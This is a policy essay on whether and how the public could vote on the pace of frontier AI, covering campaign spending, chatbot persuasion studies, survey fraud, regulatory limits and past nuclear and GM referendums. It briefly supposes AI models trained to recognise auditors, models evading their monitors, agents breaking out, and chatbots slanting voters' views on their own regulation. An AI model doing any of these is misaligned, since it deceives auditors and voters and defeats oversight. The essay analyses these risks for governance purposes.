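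Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors by late September. Much less reached individual races, with a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Meta had put $65 million into the midterms but got $25 million of it back in October (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

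The table shows some of the closest races. The Colorado and North Carolina figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the rest come from Sataua. Other trackers' figures differ by up to a few million dollars, depending on which groups they include.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary (June) | Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores, Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
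| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future spent $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Public First $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future spent $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
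| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, a pro-regulation group $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout conceded |

The spending had little effect on policy. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda (Fortune, 2026). In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the support against her, nicknaming her "Data Center Darline". By late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

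An article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office says that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries by July, and only one had lost. But White points out that such groups like to give small sums to near-certain winners, which buys goodwill and raises their win rate.

Campaign money distorts elections as a signal about AI more than it distorts polls. Leading the Future paid for one advertisement saying that a Utah Democrat had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior", and neither mentioned AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that leaving out AI was common on both sides. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, had reported in August that most of more than 175 catalogued advertisements did not discuss AI. A Texan who voted for the "MAGA warrior" expressed no view on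 the pace of AI, but Leading the Future could still gain an ally in Congress.

Other spending tries to influence public opinion directly. According to Citation Needed, Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future that does not have to name its donors, presents its campaigns against stricter rules as broad public backing for the industry. A WIRED article reposted by Tech Oversight (2026) describes marketing agencies that pay social media influencers to promote AI, often without telling their followers who is paying. On the other side, Public First Action has a $15 million project to win Republicans over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, July 2026).

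Democratic candidates and their allies also found AI useful as a campaign issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. By some estimates, the advertisements in those 136 races cost about $60 million. Tech Oversight wants Democrats to run on this message, so it has a reason to present the trend as decisive.

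None of this has visibly made Americans want faster AI development. The share who told YouGov that AI was moving too quickly rose between June and October, while the campaigns were running. But the Democratic advertisements may have contributed to the gap that opened between the parties this autumn, as may Trump's refusal to slow down.

### When AI does the persuading

Unlike an advertisement, which makes the same case to everybody, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to change their view on one of 707 political issues, and the researchers then compared their views with those of a control group.

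The most persuasive set-up moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who were initially opposed. Conversation with an AI model moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model. In one experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and giving it better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Much of the power to persuade therefore lies with whoever trains the model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and in the most persuasive set-up nearly 30 per cent of the factual claims were wrong.

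People are harder to persuade when they have already made up their minds. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,306 Americans talked with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Effects among opposition voters were closer to 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), and were also large for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A ballot on the pace of AI would probably resemble the Massachusetts measure more than a presidential race, because most people know little about the subject.

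How long the effect lasts seems to depend on the topic. Costello and colleagues (2024) had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed in. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to argue with a chatbot for several minutes and were usually paid. Few voters would seek out such a conversation, and rival campaigns would offer chatbots too. But the models tested are at least a generation behind those of late 2026, so newer models may well be more persuasive.

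### A product that takes part in the debate about itself

A voter who is unsure how fast AI should go may well ask ChatGPT, which is made by a company the vote would bind. Tobacco companies can advertise, but they don't sell a product that smokers can ask whether the government should tax cigarettes.

There is no public evidence that any company has trained its chatbot to argue for faster AI. A slant could still arise by accident, and users might not notice. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant whose suggestions tended to favour one side. They wrote more in favour of that side, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had shifted towards it too. Most did not realise that the assistant was slanted.

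The chosen pace also affects how much influence AI has over the next vote. If the public chooses full speed, more persuasive models will be in use by the time it votes again. If the output of those models favours speed, the public could keep making the same choice, and nobody could easily tell whether people still agreed with it or had stopped hearing the other side.

The models in these experiments persuaded people mainly by giving them relevant information, and someone who changes her mind because of accurate, balanced information has a better-informed preference than before. Keeping chatbots out of the debate would therefore be a poor answer, even if it were possible. The danger is greatest when one company controls several stages of the process. In the fastest tier of Landemore's plan, the same chatbot could explain the issue to a user, ask for her opinion and help to summarise the result,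 so it could shift the opinions it is supposed to measure by several points.

### Who answers

People who want to manipulate a survey can submit fake responses instead of persuading real respondents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI respondent could pass as a person in online surveys, passing 99.8 per cent of standard quality checks. In seven national polls taken shortly before the 2024 presidential election, between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

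Those polls were nearly tied. If a share *s* of real respondents favours a slower pace, false respondents who all oppose it must make up 1 − 0.5/*s* of the sample to remove the majority. At 51 per cent support, that is 2 per cent of the sample, or 20 people in 1,000. In the CBS poll, where support was 55 per cent, it would take 9 per cent, or about 190 of the 2,051 respondents. In YouGov's October poll, where support was 71 per cent, it would take 30 per cent, or about 410 of 1,381.

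AP-NORC also found an American majority in its randomly recruited panel, so fake respondents did not create that majority either. A close vote on a specific limit would be much more vulnerable to manipulation than the general question.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI respondents are still rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that concluded "not yet". Two of its authors work for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and a third used to advise it, but Natalia Pinzón, an outside expert on survey fraud, called the analysis "rigorous". Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), a team with similar ties, accept that AI may cause problems but argue that Westwood overstates them.

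Human fraud is better documented. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found a worldwide trade in answering surveys for money, including people who sell the account numbers needed to take part. Much of what looked like bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. Real participants also use chatbots, and in one survey described in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34 per cent said they had used one to help with written answers. AI-written answers tend to be more alike and more positive than human ones, which would be a serious problem for a consultation meant to collect people's own words.

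These findings are about non-binding surveys, in which a cheater earns perhaps a few dollars. They are weak evidence of what would happen if a survey could delay a product worth billions.

### Answering for effect

Real people who each answer only once can also distort a poll if they know that it will decide something. Suppose the government will impose a six-month wait between frontier models if 60 per cent of respondents say AI is moving "too fast". Someone who thinks it is moving too fast, but wants a delay of only a few weeks, may answer "about right" because six months seems excessive. If politicians instead usually do half of what respondents ask for, the same person may answer "stop". Her answer changes even though her opinion has not, so a pollster could not safely compare these answers with those from years when the poll decided nothing.

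Taking the median of the number of months people ask for would remove most people's reason to misstate how long they want, but a party could still tell its supporters what to write, and some would follow the advice even against their own interests.

A binding poll would also give each respondent unusual influence. In a national sample of 1,000, each one represents roughly a quarter of a million American adults. Campaigners would have good reason to urge supporters to join survey panels and to try to sway the panels' existing members.

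### Who reports the result

Polls can mislead even when every question is fair and every answer is real. Suppose 52 per cent of the public wants slower AI and a company commissions ten polls of 1,000 people each, all with the same wording. There is about a two in three chance that at least one poll will show less than half in favour. The company can publish that poll and withhold the other nine, and readers would see an accurate account of a properly conducted survey.

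Summaries of written answers leave even more room for selection, and outsiders can check them only if the organisers release the answers behind them.

### What the defences stop, and what they cost

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples recruited offline | Invented respondents, and campaigners who sign up their supporters | Real participants who let a chatbot answer | Slow and expensive recruitment |
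| Identity checks | Several answers from one person | Opinions that someone shaped beforehand | Less privacy, and people without documents drop out |
| Questions published before the poll | Choosing the wording after seeing the answers | A loaded question that everybody can read | Time for campaigners to coach respondents |
| Independent organisers | A company asking only what suits it | Pressure from whoever funds the organisers | Public money, and no direct access to the companies' users |
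| Repeated measurement | A burst of advertising before a single poll | Steady influence all year round | Months of delay |
| Sortition | Buying or packing the group in advance | Lobbying of members after their selection | Weeks of members' time |

Offline recruitment is the most effective defence against false respondents, because bots can't volunteer if organisers write only to randomly chosen addresses. But it takes a lot of work, and Snohomish County's organisers had to post 15,000 letters to fill 40 seats. Identity checks are cheaper for a consultation with millions of participants, but people who have to show a passport may be less frank about the government or their employer.

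Publishing a poll's questions costs almost nothing, but doing so before the poll could give campaigners time to coach people. Organisers could instead lodge the wording, sample size and planned analysis with an outside body beforehand, and release everything on the day of the result. If they also had to register each poll before it began, a company could not run ten polls and secretly withhold nine.

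Repeated polling helps protect against campaigns whose effects fade. Suppose a campaign moves opinion by 10 points just before a poll and 40 per cent of the shift remains a month later, as in the British experiments. A second poll at that point would show a shift of only 4 points. If officials acted only when both polls agreed, the campaign's backers would have to pay for it twice. But this defence would not protect against a chatbot whose answers favour the same side every day, because there would be no sudden change to notice.

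Choosing members by lottery protects a group from bribery and lobbying until organisers announce the names. After that, bribing or lobbying the members is cheaper than lobbying a whole country. The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races this cycle would come to $790,000 for each member of the 100-person council that Frazier proposes. Organisers could keep names secret until the vote, or ban private contact with companies and campaign groups, but the names of members who serve for two years would be hard to keep secret.

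None of the six defences addresses chatbots' influence on their users. Auditors could ask the leading chatbots the ballot question thousands of times, in many phrasings, and publish the answers before the vote. A company might train its model to recognise the auditors, so a better test would study users. Researchers could pay a random half of 2,000 people to give up chatbots for the month before a vote and compare the two groups' answers. A difference of more than about 4 or 5 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test would show how far a month of chatbot use had moved opinion, but not whether the users had been misled or had learned something.

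## Turning a public verdict into a limit on AI

Even if those defences worked and a government could be sure that most people wanted AI to develop more slowly, it would still have to choose what to limit, set a numerical limit, and revise it as the models and public opinion changed.

### Five things a regulator could adjust

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest of these to check from outside. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, and a company cannot easily hide that many chips. California's frontier AI law applies to models above this threshold. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of this year's Claude models took fewer operations than that, often far fewer, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).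 Some of those models advanced the frontier, so a cap at 10²⁶ would hardly have slowed Anthropic.

Caputo (2025) had warned of a related problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Most of the laws then in preparation assumed that AI improves through ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but companies were already finding other ways to improve their models. A fixed compute cap also restricts capability less as methods improve. If the computing that a given capability requires halves every year, a company that keeps to the same cap for three years can then train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start.

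A minimum time between models, such as six months, is easy to measure and easy for voters to understand. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a new model. A company could release a much stronger system as a minor update, or improve one model a little every week and never announce a new one. The rule would therefore need some test of how much stronger a model has become.

Capability thresholds rely on such tests, which become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI traces the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 per cent, and a legal threshold of 95 per cent would never take effect.

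Indexes that combine many tests last longer, but they can give different estimates of the pace. The research group Epoch AI found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that progress on its index became 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's measure, which is based on how long a task AI can complete, showed a 40 per cent speed-up six months later. To restore the earlier pace, a government would have to cut the current one by 47 per cent according to Epoch AI's index, but by 29 per cent according to METR's measure.

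Requiring approval before release is simple to enforce because a company can't sell a model to the public in secret, but it limits only deployment, not development.

The last option is to limit how companies use new models in their own AI research. This most directly addresses the reason development has been speeding up, which is that AI now does much of the work of building its successors. It is also the hardest limit to monitor, because an outsider would need a company's internal records to know which model wrote which piece of training code.

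### What Anthropic proposed and did

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) names five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The first three would mainly give the government information, while the last two would slow development.

The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the fifth element would have the government stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei would thus let the government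 block work inside a company, going beyond the power over releases he proposed in June.

Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Six weeks sounds like the bigger sacrifice, but it probably does much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model:

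| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

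Delaying one training run achieves little because the company's other research continues in the meantime, whereas a waiting period applies again to each new model. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants a far longer slowdown, and its estimates are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Even so, someone who voted for "a six-week delay" would be unlikely to guess that it might postpone the danger by only about two days.

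### OpenAI's limit and Kaplan's objections

OpenAI would base limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model assigns a probability *p* to each fragment of a text, given the fragments before it. The average of −ln *p* over the text is the model's loss, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model predicts about as well as someone guessing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

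OpenAI measures loss after pretraining, on private code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. It also reports that Pachocki, the chief scientist, places the next jump in capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Under his proposal, companies would agree on a limit on loss and not cross it until their ability to monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

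Altman and Brockman backed the measure eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

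First, loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies train a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技 explained in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

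The second drawback is that a company could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to any fragment containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could be very capable at everything else.

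Finally, companies under a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress of that period. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that the capabilities of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, rise 52 per cent as fast when perplexity stays the same as they do otherwise, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that holds for the leading companies, which is far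 from certain, a complete freeze on perplexity would roughly halve the pace of development.

Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses progress outside pretraining and that companies' figures are hard to compare, since each uses its own code. Despite these problems, the measure still has some use. Larsen and his co-authors think a third party could easily assemble a shared test text, that auditors would notice blatant cheating, and that even a flawed limit would be better than none. But if a limit slows development by an uncertain amount, a government could not use it to hold development to a speed that voters had chosen.

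The companies would not let voters set the speed either. Altman and Brockman come closest, because they write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But they don't propose a way to ask society, and they would make the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is his own suggestion, and Anthropic chose 14 days for itself.

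### Why "too fast" gives a direction and no target

If a government did ask the public about pace, the answers would change as soon as it acted on them. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described this in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). People can rarely say what level of a policy they want, but they can say whether they want more or less than they have. Wlezien called this their relative preference, *R*:

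*R* = *D* − *A*

where *D* is the level they desire and *A* is the actual level. Wlezien found that Americans' support for more defence spending tended to fall after Congress increased it, much as a thermostat stops calling for heat once the room is warm.

Let the present pace of AI development be 100. If the typical person wants 70, then *R* is −30 and she says "too fast". She would say the same if she wanted 95 or 10.

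If the pace falls to 70, *R* reaches zero and the complaint should fade. A drop in the share saying "too fast" from 71 to 45 per cent may therefore mean that the limit is working, so the drop alone is no reason to remove it. Officials could easily misread this, and a company may argue that the public has lost interest and the limit can go.

*R* can also change without any government action. In Wlezien's data, hostility to the Soviet Union raised the level of defence spending that Americans wanted. A serious AI accident could similarly lower the pace people want, and faster research would raise the actual pace.

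The thermostat works only if people notice the actual pace of AI, and the public sees AI products but not training runs. Anthropic's December charts include three internal models, from August, September and November, that it had not released. When YouGov polled voters in early October, two of those models existed, and the public had no figures for either. If Anthropic had halved its research speed that month, voters could not have known.

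### What happens when the data are old

Delays like this can make a well-meant policy overshoot. Suppose the public always wants a pace of 70, and each quarter a regulator closes half the gap between 70 and the latest measured pace. If the measurements are current, the pace falls from 100 to 85, then to 77.5 and 73.8, and settles near 70.

Now suppose the data are two quarters old. The regulator cuts the pace by 15 points in each of the first three quarters, because the figures still show 100. By the second quarter the pace is exactly what the public wants, but the regulator doesn't know that and keeps cutting.

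| Quarter | Current data, half the gap | Old data, half the gap | Old data, a quarter of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 70 | 85 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 55 | 77.5 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 47.5 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 70.5 | 55 | 66.3 |
| 8 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 66.3 |
| 10 | 70.0 | 86.9 | 68.2 |

The pace falls to 47.5, stays there for two quarters, and then climbs to nearly 87, though nobody's preference has changed. Each swing is smaller than the last, but the pace takes years to settle. If the regulator closed more than about 62 per cent of the gap each quarter, the swings would grow. The last column shows the simplest fix, which is to react more gently. The pace then falls only about four points too far, but it takes longer to come down, which is a serious drawback if the danger is urgent.

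The upward swing could be worse in practice than in the table. While a limit is in force, researchers keep discovering better methods that they are not yet allowed to use. Larsen and his co-authors call this backlog an overhang. When the regulator relaxes the limit, companies can apply all the methods they have saved up, so a rule meant to raise the pace from 50 to 60 could briefly send it far above 100.

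### Four ways to steer better

A standing body shortens the delay. France's climate convention took nine months from its first meeting to its proposals, whereas a permanent panel or assembly could give its view every quarter. It would also need current data from inside the laboratories, which embedded evaluators could supply, or it would be judging old models. But a body that meets all year is easier to lobby than one that meets for three weekends.

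Triggers agreed in advance remove much of the delay. For example, if AI agents broke out, the waiting period could double from 60 days to 120 that same day, without another vote. But people must foresee what to watch for. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, a measure of a model's error in training. Voters in 2023 could not have chosen a sensible level of loss at which to stop.

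People can more easily judge events and abilities they can recognise. Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A voter can decide without mathematics that development should stop if models can reliably evade their monitors.

Upper and lower bounds on the pace limit the damage from a mistake. If the regulator with old data could never push the pace below 60, the pace would later rebound to 77.5 instead of 87. Voters could set the bounds every few years and leave officials to adjust the pace within them. But a bound holds even when the public has good reason to cross it, such as after an accident that makes most people want a complete stop.

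The public could also choose a level of risk and let experts work out the speed. Suppose evaluators estimate that the present pace of 100 carries a yearly risk of catastrophe of 4 in 1,000, a pace of 70 carries 2 in 1,000, and a pace of 40 carries 1 in 1,000. If the public will accept 2 in 1,000, the pace should be 70. If researchers then find a way to monitor models that halves the risk at every speed, the pace could return to 100 without another vote.

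This is the most attractive of the four, but it gives the experts enormous power. If a second team of evaluators estimated every risk to be five times higher, even a pace of 40 would carry a risk of 5 in 1,000, and the same public answer would require an even slower pace. Lifland expects such disputed judgements to be unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

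A sensible combination would set triggers and bounds based on the public's tolerance for risk, and have a standing body revise them. Experts' estimates would still have a large influence, but only within limits that voters had approved.

### If other countries keep going

The most common objection to any of these limits is that they would only move AI development elsewhere. Investors and researchers could leave for a country without limits, and rivals there would catch up. Before Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic made a similar argument about companies, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is".

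How long a country can slow down before a rival catches up depends on the size of its lead and the speed of the rival. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to 70 per cent of the present pace while its rival continues at 100 per cent. The lead shrinks by 0.3 months every month and is gone after 20 months. If the limit drives talent abroad and the rival speeds up to 110 per cent, the lead lasts 15 months. If a shortage of chips holds the rival to 80 per cent, it lasts five years.

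Amodei relies on that last possibility. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he supports three bills on chips and China and believes that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, began in 2025 as a plan to require location verification on exported chips, which would also help inspectors find large training runs. McCandlish's disclosure weakens this approach somewhat. If a company can train a frontier model with less than 10²⁶ operations, a country needs fewer chips to do the same. However, the experiments that make such efficient training possible also require chips.

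Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, chip controls might protect the lead for that long.

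An agreement would need verification, which might be enough if the race is a stag hunt. Otherwise, the agreement would also need penalties. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei now proposes a power to block models, which would answer this objection inside the United States. The two governments have so far set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not let either of them inspect the other's laboratories.

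Voters could choose two speeds, one for if China accepts a limit that inspectors can check and one for if it doesn't. The government would start with the second and switch to the first once inspectors confirmed that both sides were complying. The difference between the two speeds would also show how much of the public's desire for speed comes from fear of losing the race.

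## Votes that have slowed a technology

No country has yet voted on the pace of frontier AI, but several have voted on whether to hold back nuclear power or genetically modified (GM) crops. The table shows four of these votes.

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Should a law allowing the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start up take effect? | 64% | No, by 50.5% to 49.5% | Binding |
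| Sweden, 23 March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power should the country follow? | 76% | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7%, with 3.3% blank | Advisory |
| Switzerland, 23 September 1990 | Should the authorities license no new nuclear plants for ten years? | About 40% | Yes, by 54.5% | Binding |
| Switzerland, 27 November 2005 | Should Swiss farming stay free of GM plants and animals for five years? | 42% | Yes, by 55.7% | Binding |

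All four questions concerned deployment. Voters decided whether companies could build or run reactors and whether farmers could plant GM crops, but not whether scientists could keep studying them.

### The power station that never started

Austria had already built its only nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when the government held a referendum on whether to switch it on. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, expected voters to approve the plant and hinted that he would resign if they didn't. They rejected it by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

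Some conservatives who had no objection to nuclear power probably voted no to get rid of Kreisky. If at least 1% of no voters did this and would otherwise have voted yes, they decided the outcome. But Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority the next year.

The result held despite the narrow margin. Austria's parliament banned nuclear power generation that December and wrote the ban into the constitution in 1999. Checking compliance required no inspectors, because it was clear whether a nuclear power station was supplying the grid. But Austria continued to import electricity from neighbours with reactors, and fallout from Chernobyl still reached the country in 1986.

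### Two Swiss pauses

On the day in 1990 when Swiss voters accepted the ten-year pause, they also rejected a proposal to give up nuclear power, with 53 per cent against, as Caretti records in a yearbook of Swiss politics. The pause won 54.5 per cent of the vote and the proposal to give up nuclear power about 47 per cent, so roughly one voter in thirteen must have supported only the pause. Without those voters, the pause would have failed too.

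*Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (Menzi, 2010) reports that supporters said they wanted ten years to think and to look into other sources of energy. The campaigners also stressed that the country could return to nuclear power if it ran short of electricity.

Swiss votes on genetic engineering followed a similar pattern. In 1998 voters rejected a broad set of restrictions, with 33.2 per cent in favour, BioWorld reported. In 2005 a majority in every canton accepted a much narrower measure, a five-year moratorium on farming with GM plants and animals. The 1990 votes are better evidence that a time limit wins support, because they took place on the same day, whereas opinion could have changed between 1998 and 2005.

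Neither pause stopped much that was already under way, and stopping an existing activity is harder than banning one that nobody has started. The planned reactor at Kaiseraugst that provoked the campaign had already been abandoned before the 1990 vote, though two other projects were still under discussion. In 2005 no Swiss farmer grew GM crops. According to Hirter and Linder (2005), *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, the government argued that a moratorium would therefore change nothing in practice and would only send a bad signal to researchers.

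### What happened when the time ran out

The Swiss nuclear pause expired at the end of 2000. In 2003, voters rejected a campaign to renew it, by 1,341,673 votes to 955,624, according to Fedlex's *Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung* (2003). In 2017, after the Fukushima accident, 58 per cent backed a law that phased out nuclear power and banned new plants, as World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament wants funding details on nuclear power* notes.

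In June 2026 the lower house of parliament voted 108 to 87 to lift that ban, according to World Radio Switzerland's *Parliament now says yes to nuclear power*. Opponents then collected 131,793 signatures to force a referendum, which will take place on 28 February 2027, according to their campaign's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (Nein zu neuen AKW, 2026). The Swiss have changed their minds more than once, and voters could approve or reject each change.

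Voters wrote a five-year GM moratorium into the constitution, to last until 27 November 2010. The Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* explains that the government proposed extending it through an ordinary law before it expired, to allow more time for research. The biosafety committee SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* reports that Parliament has extended it several times since, most recently in June 2025. The moratorium now runs until the end of 2030, which will bring its total length to 25 years.

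Parliament again extended the moratorium to gain time, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Swiss citizens could have forced a vote on any extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, as supporters can fairly point out. But legislators never set a test that GM crops could pass, so there is always a case for waiting longer. An AI moratorium that lasted "until we know more" could keep being extended for the same reason.

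Gene editing has also made it harder to tell which plants the moratorium covers. Breeders can now use tools such as CRISPR to make changes that nobody can distinguish from conventional breeding, as naturalsciences.ch explains, and the United States, Canada and China do not treat such plants as genetically modified. The European Parliament has moved to treat some of them like ordinary plants, which puts pressure on Switzerland to follow, according to Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*. If a limit on AI were defined by today's training methods, it would also become hard to tell which systems it covered, probably within months.

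### What the voters thought they were deciding

The ban on genetic engineering that Swiss citizens voted on in 2005 covered only farming and was limited to five years. Shops could still sell imported GM food, and researchers could still run field trials. Hirter and Linder surveyed 1,015 Swiss citizens after the vote. Among those who had voted, 68 per cent thought the proposal was a general ban on genetic engineering, and only 46 per cent mentioned the five-year limit.

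Some people also voted no by mistake. *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten* (Menzi, 2010) reports that about 13 per cent of no voters chose no because they opposed genetic engineering, so they should have voted yes. If they had, and nobody had made the opposite mistake, the moratorium would have had about 61 per cent support instead of 55.7. The mistake did not change the result, but it would have in a vote as close as Austria's. A referendum on whether to "end unrestricted AI development" would invite the same confusion, because people who want to say no to AI would have to vote yes.

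### Sweden's phase-out, which doubled the number of reactors

After the accident at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island in 1979, Sweden's parties agreed to hold a referendum. The ballot offered three "lines", all of which promised to end nuclear power eventually:

- Line 1 would finish and use twelve reactors, then phase them out as fast as jobs and welfare allowed.
- Line 2 said the same, but added energy saving and public ownership of power stations.
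- Line 3 would build no more reactors and close the six already running within ten years.

Line 2 came first, 0.4 points ahead of Line 3. Supporters of nuclear power could say that 58 per cent had voted for Line 1 or Line 2, and so for twelve reactors, while opponents could say that nearly 97 per cent had voted for a phase-out. Both claims were true, because nobody could vote to keep nuclear power permanently. Offering two nearly identical lines also split the votes of people who wanted the reactors completed.

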